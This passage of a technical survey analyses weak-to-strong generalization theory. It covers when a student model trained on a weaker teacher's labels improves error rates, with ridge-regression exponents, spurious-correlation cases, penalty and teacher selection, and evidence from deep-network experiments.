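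A better exponent therefore requires z_s to be below z_t. The "strong" student has to learn fewer directions than its weak teacher.

The student also has to learn far fewer directions than it has weak labels. If K_s equals m, the second part of its variance is σ²K_t/n, which is the teacher's whole variance. This is the case for a student that interpolates fewer labels than it has features, which is why a shortage of labels reduced the error only by a constant percentage in the section on unpenalised students. In their discussion of very wide models, Wu and colleagues say that a student with a very small penalty can also improve the exponent for some values of m. That contradicts their own theorem, which implies that such a student's variance is of the same order as its teacher's.

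### Variance reduction: a teacher that stops improving

Suppose α = 2, r = 0.5, and the teacher has n features and a penalty of λ_t = 1/n. Then (n/λ_t)^(1/2) = n, so K_t = n and the variance is of order σ²n/n = σ². The teacher's error therefore does not fall as it gets more true labels, which is the tempered overfitting described in the second section.

The student has at least n features and is trained on n weak labels. The table shows its error for n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, ignoring constant factors.

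| Student's penalty λ_s | Directions learned K_s | Bias | Variance | Error exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| n^(1/3) ≈ 22 | 22 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2/3 |
| n^(1/2) = 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| n = 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |

With λ_s = n^(1/3), the student's error is of order n^(−2/3), which is about 0.002 for n = 10,000 true labels and 0.0001 for a million. The student needs only n^(1/3) features for this, so at n = 10,000 a student with about 22 features can outperform a teacher with 10,000 features.

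The quadratic limit of Medvedev and colleagues does not apply here, because this teacher has overfitted noisy labels.

Wu and colleagues give exact conditions for any teacher whose variance is of higher order than its bias. Write m = n^u for the number of weak labels and n^(w_s) for the student's width, and let q = min{r, 1/2}. The student improves the exponent if and only if

(1 − z_t)/(2αR) < z_s < min{z_t, u},

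w_s + (2αq − 1)z_s > 1 − z_t.

The lower limit on z_s keeps the student's bias below the teacher's variance, and the upper limit keeps out enough of the teacher's noise. The second line ensures that the student has enough features.

The range of useful student penalties narrows as the teacher's penalty approaches its best value. The next table uses the same α, r and teacher width, with n weak labels and a wide student.

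| Teacher's penalty λ_t | Teacher's exponent | Values of λ_s that improve it | Best student exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0 | between 1/n and n | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | between 1 and n^(1/2) | 2/3 |
| n^(1/3) | 2/3 | none | 2/3 |
| n^(1/2) | 1/2 | none | 1/2 |

The last teacher's penalty is so strong that the teacher has lost part of the target, and no positive λ_s recovers it. Moniri and Hassani found the same pattern for features of equal variance.

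For the teacher with λ_t = 1/n, adding weak labels improves the best exponent only until there are n of them. The formulas give a best exponent of 2u/3 when u is below 1. With 10,000 true labels and 100 weak ones, for example, u is 1/2 and the student's error is about 0.05. Beyond n weak labels, the student's penalty λ_s has to grow in proportion to m to keep the penalty per example, λ_s/m, at n^(−2/3).

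With very many weak labels, limiting the student's width can replace the penalty. If λ_s stays fixed while m grows, the penalty per example vanishes and K_s equals the number of features. A student with n^(1/3) features then learns n^(1/3) directions and again reaches the exponent 2/3. Limiting the features filters the teacher's noise much better than limiting the labels, because the student still has enough data to average out whatever it cannot represent.

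An exponent does not determine how large n must be before the gain appears. Suppose the noise variance in the example is 0.0001 instead of 1. The teacher's error then levels off at about 0.0001 once it has 100 true labels. The student with λ_s = n^(1/3) still has a bias of n^(−2/3), so it does worse than the teacher until n reaches about a million. A penalty suited to the lower noise would help much sooner, giving the student an error of about 0.00001 with 10,000 true labels and λ_s = 0.05. But choosing that penalty requires knowing how noisy the true labels were.

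*Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* reports this kind of crossover on real images with noise added to the labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the error of one kernel model fell at the noiseless rate, then stopped falling as the noise began to dominate.

### Bias reduction: a teacher with too few features

A student can also improve the exponent when the teacher's main error is bias. This requires r to be above 1/2 and the teacher to be narrow. Each random feature mixes many directions, so a teacher that fits the target with few features also puts weight on directions it does not need. For r above 1/2, this adds an error of order

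K_t^(1−α)/N_t.

If the teacher has n^(w_t) features, the exponent of this error is w_t + (α − 1)z_t. A student with more features can represent the target without the unwanted weight, and its penalty suppresses any of it that comes from the teacher.

For example, let α = 2, r = 1, λ_t = 1 and N_t = n^0.3. With 10,000 true labels, the teacher has about 16 features and learns about 16 directions. Ignoring constants, with noise variance 1, its error has three parts:

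- 0.00002 from the target beyond those directions;
- 0.004 from the randomness of its few features;
- 0.0016 from label noise.

The second part dominates, so the teacher's exponent is 0.6. A student with n weak labels, n^0.6 features and λ_s = n^0.6 learns only n^0.2 directions, and its exponent is 0.8. At n = 10,000, the student has about 250 features, learns about 6 directions and has an error of about 0.0006.

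For a teacher of width n^0.3, no value of λ_t gives an exponent above 0.6, so the student here is not correcting a badly chosen penalty. In this respect the teacher resembles Medvedev and colleagues' narrow teacher, whose error came from its width alone.

Wu and colleagues' conditions for this case become easier to read in terms of the teacher's exponent, e_t = w_t + (α − 1)z_t. It must be below 2αRz_t, so that the teacher's narrow width is the main source of bias, and below the best exponent any teacher could reach. The student then has to satisfy

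- e_t/(2αR) < z_s < z_t, so that it learns enough of the target but fewer directions than the teacher;
- w_s + (α − 1)z_s > e_t, which implies that it is wider than the teacher;
- z_s < min{u, 1 − e_t, 1 + u − z_t − e_t}, so that the noise in the true labels and the limited number of weak labels do not cancel the gain.

In the example, z_s can be between 0.15 and 0.3. With 10,000 true and 10,000 weak labels, this means λ_s is between about 40 and 630. Under variance reduction, a far wider range of penalties helped the worst teacher.

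The gain does not depend on label noise. If the true labels are clean, the formulas give this teacher's student a best exponent of 6/7, or about 0.86. A quadratic gain like the one in the previous section would give 1.2. The student cannot achieve that here because the eigenvalues fall gradually, with no gap between the directions that contain the target and those that contain the teacher's unwanted weight. Each direction the student adds therefore contains some of both.

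Wu and colleagues conclude that only variance reduction is possible with unlimited weak labels. This conclusion depends on their summing the loss over examples. They hold the exponent of λ_s fixed while m grows, so the penalty per example vanishes and the student's width alone determines how many directions it learns. If λ_s instead grows in proportion to m, the penalty per example stays the same, so K_s does too. By their theorem, the exponent for the student in the example then stays at 0.8 however many weak labels it has.

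### The exponent that no student can beat

By the formulas for bias and variance, a model that learns n^z directions has an exponent of at most the smaller of 2αRz and 1 − z. The first grows with z and the second shrinks, so the best value is where they meet, at z = 1/(1 + 2αR). The exponent there is

2αR/(1 + 2αR).

The same limit applies to the student, with the smaller of z_s and z_t in place of z. If the teacher reaches this limit, no student trained only on its labels can improve on the teacher's exponent. With α = 2, the limit is 2/3 for r = 0.5 and 0.8 for r = 1, so both students in the examples reach their limits.

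For r up to 1, this is also the minimax rate, meaning that no method that learns from n noisy true labels can guarantee a faster rate for every target satisfying the source condition. As with the posterior-mean limit in the ridge section, a different training rule for the student would not improve on it. For r above 1, ridge regression does not reach the minimax rate. With α = 2 and r = 2, for example, the minimax exponent is 8/9, but both teacher and student are limited to 4/5.

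Reaching the limit requires a wide enough teacher as well as the right penalty. Defilippis and colleagues show that the teacher needs at least about n^(1 − 2αq/(1+2αR)) features. That is n^(1/3) in the first example and n^0.6 in the second, where the teacher has only n^0.3. So a teacher can have the best penalty for its width and still have an exponent that could be improved.

The limit concerns exponents only. The theorem leaves open whether a student could reduce a well-tuned teacher's error by a constant factor.

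### From the formulas to the actual error

All these exponents come from deterministic equivalents, so the actual errors might behave differently. For the teacher, Defilippis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap between the formula and the actual error is a small fraction of that error, and that this fraction shrinks as the numbers of examples and features grow. Their guarantee covers the teacher with λ_t = 1/n, so its actual error also stops falling.

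For the student, Wu and colleagues prove only an additive bound. The gap is at most a certain margin, which may be much larger than the error. Under favourable conditions and ignoring logarithms, the margin is of order

1/√(min{n, m, N_t, N_s}).

In the variance example with n = 10,000 and a wide student, the margin is 0.01, about five times the predicted error of 0.002. If the student has only n^(1/3) features, the margin is about 0.2. Collecting more data does not help, because the predicted error falls as n^(−2/3), while the wide student's margin falls only as n^(−1/2). The bound therefore cannot confirm that the student's actual error falls as n^(−2/3).

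When errors fall slowly, the bound is strong enough to cover some students that improve the exponent. Wu and colleagues point to the range where α is close to 1 and r is close to 0. There the bound even covers cases where the teacher's error does not fall at all and the student's falls at the minimax rate. But learning in this range is very slow. With α = 1.1 and r = 0.1, the best exponent is 0.18, so halving the error takes about 47 times as many true labels.

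Wu and colleagues conjecture that the student's formula is also accurate in relative terms for a broad class of feature covariances and targets. A proof would show that the exponents in this section also hold for the actual error. The conjecture is hard to prove because the student's error depends on two sets of random features and two samples. Their existing proof first treats the teacher as fixed and averages over the student's randomness, then averages over the teacher's. The first step produces products of the teacher's coefficients and its errors, and the available bounds on these products do not shrink along with the student's error.

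Both guarantees also assume that certain sums of squared features stay close to their averages. Independent Gaussian features satisfy this, but Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many non-linear features do not. They expect that a longer proof could cover the case where inputs and weights are spread evenly over a sphere.

Simulations support the formulas beyond what the theorems cover. In a Gaussian linear model with 20,000 dimensions, Wu and colleagues compared teachers and students over a range of n, averaging 25 runs. They tested three kinds of teacher:

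- One had too weak a penalty, and its error stayed flat as n grew. A well-tuned student's error fell at the minimax rate.
- One was limited by bias and had clean labels. Two of its three students had a better exponent.
- One had the best penalty, and none of its students improved the exponent.

In all three cases, the measured errors closely matched both the formulas and the predicted rates.

A second set of experiments used non-linear features. One had Gaussian inputs and labels that were a smooth function of a single direction plus noise, and the other used MNIST images. Teacher and student had the same number of features and the same number of examples, and the teacher's penalty was half the student's. Wu and colleagues evaluated the error formula by estimating the feature covariance and the target's coefficients from a large sample of the data. Over 10 runs, the student's error again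 stayed close to the formula's value as the number of features changed. The MNIST experiment supports the formula on real images, but it did not measure how fast the student's error falls with the number of true labels.

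## Which assumptions do the guarantees share, and what happens when they fail?

Nearly all the guarantees assume that the student's features or penalty can separate the target from the teacher's errors. Most also assume that someone who knows the target chooses the penalty strength or the stopping time. The table lists the main theorems and their assumptions.

| Theorem | Features assumed | Teacher's and student's features | Source of teacher error | Weak labels | Student's regularisation | Result |
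|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sahai | Gaussian, two levels of variance | Nested, better for the student | Too few true labels | Fewer than features | None | Error tends to zero |
| Xue and colleagues | A few main directions, many small ones | Different | Limits of its features | Many | Ridge, possibly near zero | Formula for inherited error |
| Dong and colleagues | Gaussian, few directions | Partly overlapping | Label noise | More than directions | None | Exact variance |
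| Moniri and Hassani | Gaussian, equal variances | Same | Label noise, weak penalty | Proportional to features | Ridge | Exact condition for a gain |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, first model | Power-law variances | Same | Label noise | Fewer than features | None | Sign of the gain |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Random features | Same kind, student wider | Too few features | Unlimited | Early stopping | Error up to quadratically smaller |
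| *What Makes a Strong Model?* | Bounded fourth moments | May differ | Label noise | Above a threshold | Few training steps | Error bounds |
| Wu and colleagues | Concentrated, power-law variances | Same kind, drawn separately | Label noise or too few features | A power of n | Ridge | Faster fall in error |
| *Quantifying the Gain* | Any | May differ | Any | Unlimited | Projection onto a convex set | Gain at least the disagreement |

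Except for the last row, the theorems also draw the teacher's inputs, the student's inputs and the test inputs from a single distribution.

Gaussian features are probably the least important of these assumptions. Dong and colleagues need them only for their exact variance formula, and otherwise allow any features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. *What Makes a Strong Model?* only limits how large the features' fourth moments may be relative to their variances. Where features fail the concentration condition of Wu and colleagues, only simulations support their formulas. Wu and Sahai assume Gaussian features throughout. They suggest, but have not proved, that light-tailed features would also work, because rotating such features keeps their tails light.

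### A target outside the leading directions

Wu and Sahai's proof that accuracy can jump from guessing to perfect assumes that the target lies on a single favoured feature. In an appendix, they argue heuristically that this assumption is necessary. If the target is spread equally over two favoured features, their formula predicts an accuracy of at most about 80%, even with true labels.

That argument is mistaken because it computes the contamination one feature at a time and leaves out the products between features. The favoured features all have the same variance, so rotating the coordinates turns a target spread over two of them into a target on one. If both features are also among the teacher's favoured ones, the theorem applies and the accuracy still tends to 100%.

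The jump to perfection fails if part of the target lies among the low-variance features. The student then learns only the favoured part, and its error tends to the angle between that part and the whole target, divided by 180°. If the favoured part accounts for 90% of the target's variance, the angle is about 18° and the error tends to about 10%. If it accounts for half, the error tends to 25%.

Real data also have leading directions with unequal variances, in which case a second round of training can increase the error. Suppose the target depends equally on two directions, one with twice the variance of the other. With heavy shrinkage, as in the theorem, a model trained on true labels weights them 2 to 1. If it has enough labels to make random errors negligible, it is wrong on 10% of inputs. A student with the same features multiplies the weights by the variances again, so the ratio becomes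 4 to 1 and the error rises to 17%.

The guarantees require the target to lie along an eigenvector of the feature covariance with a large eigenvalue. Wu and Sahai observe that real targets rarely do, and that when they don't, a student can be expected to move between intermediate levels of error.

### When the student imitates

The theorem also assumes that the student's features give the teacher's wrong direction very little variance. Wu and Sahai conjecture that a third regime appears when this variance is intermediate. In that regime, the student would learn to imitate the teacher once it has enough weak labels, even though it still has more features than labels.

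The shrinkage factor from the first section gives an idea of how this would happen. In the first worked setting for their theorem, the feature that decides the label has a variance of about 4,000 for the student. The low-variance features supply a penalty of about 4 billion divided by the number of weak labels. The teacher is right on 62% of inputs. Suppose its wrong direction has variance 100 for the student instead of 1. Ignoring constants, the student does as follows:

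| Weak labels | Share of true signal kept | Share of teacher's error kept | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 1 million | 50% | 2% | 95% |
| 10 million | 91% | 20% | 84% |
| 100 million | 99% | 71% | 66% |

More labels weaken the built-in penalty. The student has learned nearly all of the true signal by 10 million labels, so from further labels it mostly learns the teacher's error. If the variance in the wrong direction were lower, the student would start to imitate the teacher later. This fits with Wu and Sahai, who expect the range of successful learning to widen as this variance falls.

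### Systematic errors

The gains in the table come mostly from removing variance, or errors in the student's low-variance directions. Systematic errors in its main directions survive.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that both use kernel ridge regression. The teacher's fixed penalty gives it a systematic bias, and the student's inputs follow a different distribution from the teacher's. The paper proves that a student trained to match the teacher's predictions then has an error above a fixed constant for any sample size, even if the student's own penalty is tuned.

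Their remedy uses the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead of the labels. Each round has three steps:

- compute the student's errors on the inputs with true labels;
- train the teacher to predict those errors;
- use its predictions on the student's inputs to correct the student.

Suppose the teacher shrinks everything it learns by half. A student that copies it keeps half of the true coefficient, which leaves an error equal to a quarter of the signal's variance. With the new method, the student also has half of the coefficient after one round. The teacher then learns half of what is missing, so the student has three quarters after two rounds and 97% after five. By then the error is only 0.1% of the signal's variance. (This ignores label noise, which a student without a penalty would eventually fit as well.)

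Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that their method can reach the best possible rate in the setting where copying fails. But the method needs the teacher's true labels and a new round of teacher training for every correction, neither of which is available in ordinary weak-to-strong learning.

### Spurious correlations

Another kind of systematic error can arise when most waterbirds in a photo collection appear against water, so that a model learns to rely on the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a regression version of this problem. Core features determine the label, and a background feature has a different average in a majority and a minority group. The minority's share may differ between the teacher's training data, the student's unlabelled inputs and the test set.

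The teacher's features mix the core features with the background. For each core feature, the teacher in effect fits a line for how the coefficient changes with the background, although the true coefficient is constant. In the simplest case, the student's features contain nothing of the teacher's background feature, so the student learns one coefficient per core feature, equal to the value of the teacher's line at the average background of the student's inputs. A fitted line is most accurate at the average of the data used to fit it, so the student does best when its inputs contain the same minority share as the teacher's training data.

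Liu and colleagues derive formulas for the teacher's and student's errors. They conclude that, given enough weak labels, the student always improves on the teacher when the minority group's share of the teacher's data equals its share of the student's inputs, but may do worse when the shares differ. In their example of a loss, the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's inputs and half of the test set. If there is one background feature and the squared distance between the groups' averages is 20 times the variance within a group, their formulas give an error of 2.2 for the teacher and 2.8 for the student. These errors are in units of the label-noise variance times the number of core features per true label.

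These formulas cannot be right for two separate groups. The average error on a mixed test set has to be the weighted average of the errors on the two groups, so it must change linearly with the minority's share. In the formulas, it changes quadratically. They leave out the variance that the difference between the groups adds to the background feature. With that variance included, and with many true labels per feature, the errors are 2.07 for the teacher and 1.31 for the student. The student still gains, though less than with matching shares, when its error would be 1.0. (Liu and colleagues' simulations agree with the printed formulas, perhaps because they drew the background feature from a single distribution around the overall average.)

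A loss is still possible on one of the groups. The next table uses the corrected calculation for a teacher whose training data are 10% minority-group examples.

| Test set | Teacher | Student, 10% minority inputs | Student, 50% minority inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half minority | 4.29 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Majority only | 1.43 | 1.00 | 2.14 |

The student trained on balanced inputs halves the teacher's error on balanced test data but does worse than the teacher on the majority. This is consistent with the projection theorem from *Quantifying the Gain*, which guarantees a gain only on the distribution that the student's inputs are drawn from.

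Experiments on images agree with the main prediction. Liu and colleagues trained new output layers on frozen image networks, using four datasets with misleading backgrounds or attributes. When the teacher's data were imbalanced, the average gain was positive for a student whose unlabelled inputs were equally imbalanced. The gain shrank as those inputs became more balanced, even though balancing them is a natural way to reduce bias.

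They also propose retraining the student on the inputs it is most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the weak labels less than cross-entropy does. This needs no group labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the four collections. When the teacher's data are imbalanced and the student's are balanced, part of the benefit comes from discarding minority examples, which brings the student's inputs closer to the teacher's training data.

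### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. They then trained and tested the student on corrupted photographs. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

The projection theorem holds however bad the teacher is, so poor weak labels alone do not explain these losses, and at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. The student may have had too few images, or features that could not represent the classes well once the images were corrupted. The student also trained with cross-entropy and was judged on accuracy, so the squared-error result does not apply directly.

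Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted average of several teachers' predictions. The student first learns from the inputs on which all the teachers agree. Training then adjusts the student and the weights to reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the weighted average, so teachers whose predictions are closer to the student's gain weight. For image classification, they report a 55% improvement over the best alternative method. RAVEN relies on some teachers being more accurate than others on the new inputs, because no weighting can remove a mistake that all the teachers make.

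### Choosing the penalty without the truth

In practice, a researcher usually chooses a penalty by testing on held-out labels. If the held-out labels are also weak, this procedure rewards copying the teacher. The average squared difference between student and teacher equals

student's error + teacher's error − 2E[(f_s − f*)(f_t − f*)],

where f_s, f_t and f* are the student, the teacher and the target. The last term lowers the validation error of a student that makes the same mistakes as its teacher.

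In one example, the ridgeless teacher from the ridge section is trained on two true labels per feature with noise variance 1, and has an excess error of 1.00. Its student has the same features and unlimited weak labels.

| Student's penalty λ_s | Validation error on weak labels | True excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Validation selects λ_s = 0 and the student gains nothing. With fewer weak labels, the validation error still rises with every increase in λ_s in this model, so the choice would be the same. Early stopping has the same problem, because the student keeps getting closer to the weak labels as training continues. (Stopping is not always needed. Oh and colleagues point out that it was essential for Medvedev and colleagues because their student trains on the whole distribution of weak labels, but that it is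 not strictly required in their own finite-sample setting.)

Held-out weak labels are more useful if the teacher's errors are unrelated to anything the student can learn, because the last term in the formula is then the same for every penalty and the weak labels act like true labels with extra noise. But a researcher who has only weak labels cannot check whether the errors meet this condition.

The first section gave an example of two targets that the same weak labels could not distinguish. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves more generally that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine whether a student gains.

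What is missing, however, is a single number. For a given teacher and student, expanding the squares gives

gain = E[f_t²] − E[f_s²] − 2E[f*(f_t − f_s)].

A researcher can estimate the first two terms from unlabelled inputs, and the third by averaging y(f_t − f_s) over a small set of inputs with true labels y. This set must not include the teacher's training data, because the teacher was fitted to those labels.

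In the table's example with λ_s = 1, the gain is 0.50. Estimating it from 80 new true labels gives a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain is about two standard errors above zero. The number of labels needed for this precision does not depend on how many features the models have. The same labels can also be used to choose the penalty λ_s. In this model, the best λ_s depends on the unknown target only through the average E[f*f_t]. Estimating that average from 80 labels gives the student an expected excess error of about 0.53, close to the optimum of 0.50. With thousands of features, a model trained on those 80 labels alone would learn very little.

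Checking more candidates takes more labels, but the number of labels grows more slowly than the number of candidates. In Li and Cai's simulations of unrelated comparisons, getting every sign right with 90% probability took 175 true labels for 2 comparisons and 749 for 256. When the comparisons were duplicates of each other, about 100 labels were enough in every case.

### Choosing a teacher

*Accuracy Is Not Value* is mainly about which teachers a student should learn from. The student reproduces only the teacher errors that its own features can represent, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best.

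Suppose a student can represent the target and trains on unlimited weak labels with no penalty. Teacher A has an error of 1, all of it within the student's features. Teacher B has an error of 3, but only 0.1 of it is within those features. A student trained on A's labels has an error of 1, and one trained on B's labels has an error of 0.1.

Weighting the teachers by accuracy does not solve the problem. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate average of their predictions gives A a weight of 3/4 and B 1/4, and a student trained on it has an error of 0.57. The best weights for the student are 1/11 and 10/11, which lower its error to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that this kind of mistake can make the ratio of excess errors arbitrarily large. Choosing the teacher with the largest gain can also fail. A teacher with an error of 10, of which the student inherits 0.5, produces a larger gain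 than B but a worse student.

The right weights depend on the target, so choosing them requires some true labels. With m teachers, at most m − 1 numbers are unknown, however many features the student has. If the expected squared label is at most v for every input, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most v(m − 1)/N with N true labels. For five teachers and 400 labels, that is 0.01v. Knowing exactly how the teachers were trained can further reduce the number of true labels needed. These results assume squared error, a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels, and the same penalty for every teacher.

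Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data, so it is still unclear how often accuracy is a misleading guide to a teacher's value in practice. In one constructed collection of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Jeon and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between teacher and student accuracy, and RAVEN usually gave the most accurate teacher the highest weight. But most of their teachers differed only in the random seed used for training. These teachers probably make similar kinds of errors, in which case the most accurate one is also likely to pass on the least error. Accuracy is a less reliable guide for teachers with different features, such as a language model and a human expert.

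## Do the results carry over to deep networks?

Several predictions of the linear theory also hold in experiments with deep networks. Students often beat their teachers, too much training on weak labels can reduce the gain, and the size of the gain depends on which of the teacher's errors the student picks up. But the theory's guarantees do not extend to deep networks, because its theorems assume that the features stay fixed, and a deep network can change its features as it learns.

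### Gains in language models

The original experiments, by Burns and colleagues in 2023, used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The teachers included models at about the level of GPT-2, and the strongest student was GPT-4.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
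| What the model predicts | One of two answers, in 22 datasets | The best next move | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred |
| Passes over the weak labels | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| PGR | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 for the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Larger students had a higher PGR on the language tasks but a lower one on chess. Training on weak labels made some chess students worse than they were before fine-tuning. On chess, when each student became the teacher of a slightly larger one, the final student did better than one trained directly on the first teacher's labels. The same procedure helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

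The students' pretraining data may have included the answers. To check whether this explained the results, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label images for a student network pretrained without labels. The student was still significantly more accurate than AlexNet.

The linear theory allows all these outcomes. In it, the gain depends on where the target and the teacher's errors lie among the student's features, so the theory could not have predicted which of the three tasks would go best without measurements of both. Burns and colleagues left open why language tasks went so much better than reward modelling.

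### Stopping early

In the linear models, a student that trains for too long copies more of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in reward modelling when the student was much larger than the teacher. Accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had seen every weak label once. No example had been repeated, so the student was learning the teacher's systematic errors from new examples rather than memorising individual ones, as in the one-pass analysis of *What Makes a Strong Model?*. When teacher and student were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

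To measure the cost of overtraining, they used true labels to find the best stopping point, which a real weak-to-strong learner could not do. Compared with training to the end, this raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks. Stopping according to held-out weak labels left the PGR on language tasks 0.10 below the best, so it achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. This fits the argument in the previous section that validation on weak labels rewards copying. (The best accuracies may be slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck.)

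### Regularising the student

In the linear approximation, keeping the weights close to their pretrained values has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Burns and colleagues briefly tried similar methods, such as fine-tuning only some of the layers, but did not find strong results.

A different kind of regularisation worked much better on the language tasks. Their "confidence loss" trains the student towards a mixture of two answers:

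target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer,

where the student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, and the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.4. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement.

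With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It also made the choice of stopping point less important. For students much larger than their teachers, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised the PGR by about 0.15 under ordinary training, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

These results support the idea that a student must be kept from fitting the errors in its labels, but they do not test the ridge theorems. A ridge penalty shrinks the student's response to the labels, whereas the confidence loss strengthens the student's own predictions. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher, and otherwise hurts. The loss made smaller students slightly worse and did not help on every dataset. It also relies on some knowledge of the true labels, because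 the rounding threshold is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits datasets with balanced classes.

### Which errors the student copies

The linear theory also predicts that a student copies the errors its main features can express. Students in the experiments agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so they did copy some of its errors. For example, if a teacher is right on 70 of 100 inputs and the student agrees with it on 80, they share at least 10 mistakes.

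Larger students shared fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. In the linear models, capacity alone does not determine what a student copies. A wide student can represent all of its teacher's errors and still learn them slowly, because the errors lie in low-variance directions. Burns and colleagues also ran initial tests with artificial errors and found larger gains when the errors were harder to imitate.

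Another experiment changed the student's features before training it on weak labels. In reward modelling, the student was first trained to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without data on which replies people had preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. In a linear model, this would correspond to increasing the variance of the features that matter for the task. However, some of the replies may have come from people or from stronger models, so the text may have helped the student.

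Xue and colleagues tested the role of features more directly. Their formula for the inherited error, ‖P_s(I − P_t)y‖²/m, requires the true labels y, so they instead used the norm of P_s(I − P_t), which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels. They compared this norm with the test error of students trained by many different teachers.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | What the student trained |
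|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three sets of molecular properties | A linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into features | 22 other models of this kind | Two sets of moral judgements | A linear layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | All its weights |

Xue and colleagues report that a smaller norm went with a lower student error in all three experiments, with strong rank correlations. The norm also predicted the error better than the teacher's size did. On the reading task, among the smaller teachers, size was only weakly related to the student's error, but the norm still predicted it well.

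The Qwen-7B experiment is the hardest test because full fine-tuning has no fixed features for calculating the norm. Xue and colleagues instead used the pretrained models' activations across all layers, since the final layer alone gave worse results. They also had to choose a cutoff for the main directions and an effective penalty, and the correlations may depend on those choices.

The correlations are with the student's error rather than its gain over the teacher. A more capable teacher will tend to have both a smaller norm and a better student, so even a perfect correlation would not show that any student had beaten its teacher. The norm also reflects the worst possible labels instead of the task's actual labels, so it can help a researcher rank teachers but does not predict the size of the student's error.

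### More weak labels

In the linear models, more weak labels average out random errors but also let the student copy systematic errors more accurately. Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited weak labels would imitate its teacher perfectly. That is true if the student can represent the teacher's rule, but otherwise, under the linear theory, the student can keep some of its improvement over the teacher.

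Evidence from large language models suggests that too many weak labels can be harmful. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that beyond some point, more teacher-labelled examples made students overfit to their teachers. The gain shrank towards zero, even when the student had much more capacity. This finding concerns only the upper limit on the number of weak labels. The linear model in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* also has a lower limit, below which the student has too few labels to gain.

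### A student that learns its own features

Oh and colleagues prove weak-to-strong gains for a student whose features change during training. The student is a small convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters to every patch of an image. The teacher is linear. Each input has three patches, of which two contain patterns related to the label and one contains only noise. The patterns are of two kinds:

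- An easy pattern always looks the same, like a dog's face.
- A hard pattern can appear with either sign, like a tail that may be lighter or darker than its background.

A linear filter that responds positively to a light tail responds negatively to a dark one. The teacher therefore cannot use tails, and does no better than chance when an image shows nothing else. The student can learn light tails with one filter and dark tails with another, and use both as evidence for "dog".

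The student learns about tails (a hard pattern) from images that also show a face (an easy one), which the teacher labels correctly. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 images have two easy patterns, 300 have one of each kind and 300 have two hard patterns. The teacher correctly labels the 700 with an easy pattern and about half of the rest. Hard patterns then appear with the right label about 600 times, 300 in the mixed images and 300 in the images with two hard patterns. They appear with the wrong label only about 300 times, so the student learns the right association.

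When weak labels are scarce, the student fits all of them, mostly by memorising the noise in each image. Whether this is benign depends on the ratio of survival a to contamination c, as in Wu and Sahai's linear model. The hard pattern adds up over the training images that contain it, while the memorised noise from different images mostly cancels. Ignoring constants, this gives

(a/c)² = m p² h⁴/(σ⁴ d),

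where m is the number of weak labels, p the share of images with both kinds of pattern, h the strength of the hard pattern, σ² the noise variance and d the number of pixels in a patch. If this quantity is above a certain constant, the student's error on images with only hard patterns falls exponentially as it grows. Below another constant, the student's overall error is at least 0.12 times the share of such images.

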